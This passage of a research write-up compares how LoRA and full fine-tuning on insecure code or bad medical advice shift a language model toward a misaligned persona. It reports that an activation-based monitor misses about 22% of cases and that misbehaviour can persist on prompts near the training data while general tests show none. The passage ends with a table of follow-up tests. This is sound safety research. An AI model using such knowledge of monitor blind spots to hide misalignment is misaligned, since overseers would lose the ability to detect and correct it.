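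They suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, and instead strengthens a persona already in the model. This fits the finding that the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as the rank (the number of directions LoRA can add to each weight matrix) increased from 1 to 64. However, misalignment did not peak at low ranks in the models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

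Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona direction with both secure and insecure code, and the average cosine across four seeds was nearly the same (−0.065 for secure code and −0.073 for insecure code). The evidence for a route specific to harmful data is therefore the positive shift with LoRA, which didn't occur with secure code.

Full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only part of the weight change, misalignment returned gradually as they restored more directions, which suggests that the change is spread over many directions. The persona direction from the medical model differed from the one for code. Their cosine was 0.27 after correcting for how hidden states usually vary, whereas directions from repeated runs on code had cosines of 0.75 to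 0.84. Removing the code direction from the medical model didn't stop its misbehaviour.

The LoRA evidence comes from code and the full fine-tuning evidence from medical advice, so this comparison changes the data as well as the method. When Nghiem and colleagues kept the data the same, the drifts from the two methods agreed much more closely, with a cosine of at least 0.91 in every dangerous test run. Their models were smaller, their dangerous data consisted of bad advice, and their monitor used seven trait directions. The two methods may therefore produce different drifts for insecure code in a large model and similar ones for bad advice in small models. Either way, the monitor's 22% miss rate under full fine-tuning is a reason to recalibrate it when the training method changes.

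### What to test next

Neither an internal measurement nor a behaviour test is reliable enough to use alone. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work in which misalignment disappeared on general test questions but remained on prompts resembling the training data. Drake and Eberstadt found that one model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the plain format used for training and 2.1% of the time in its normal chat format. The behaviour test should therefore include both formats and some prompts close to the training data. The table lists what each combination of internal and behavioural results may mean.

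| Internal shift | Behaviour change | What it may mean | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The shift causes the behaviour, or training causes both separately | Add and remove the direction, and compare each result with a random control of equal size |
| Yes | No | The drift is harmless, the behaviour hasn't appeared yet, or the questions don't elicit it | Train a matched model on harmless answers, test later checkpoints, and use prompts closer to the training data |
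| No | Yes | The change lies along another direction or at another layer, the threshold doesn't fit, or the starting model was already misaligned | Test the starting model's behaviour, recalibrate the threshold, and build a new direction from the misaligned answers |
| No | No | Training caused no such change, or both tests are too weak to detect it | Run both tests on a model known to be misaligned, and increase the number of answers |
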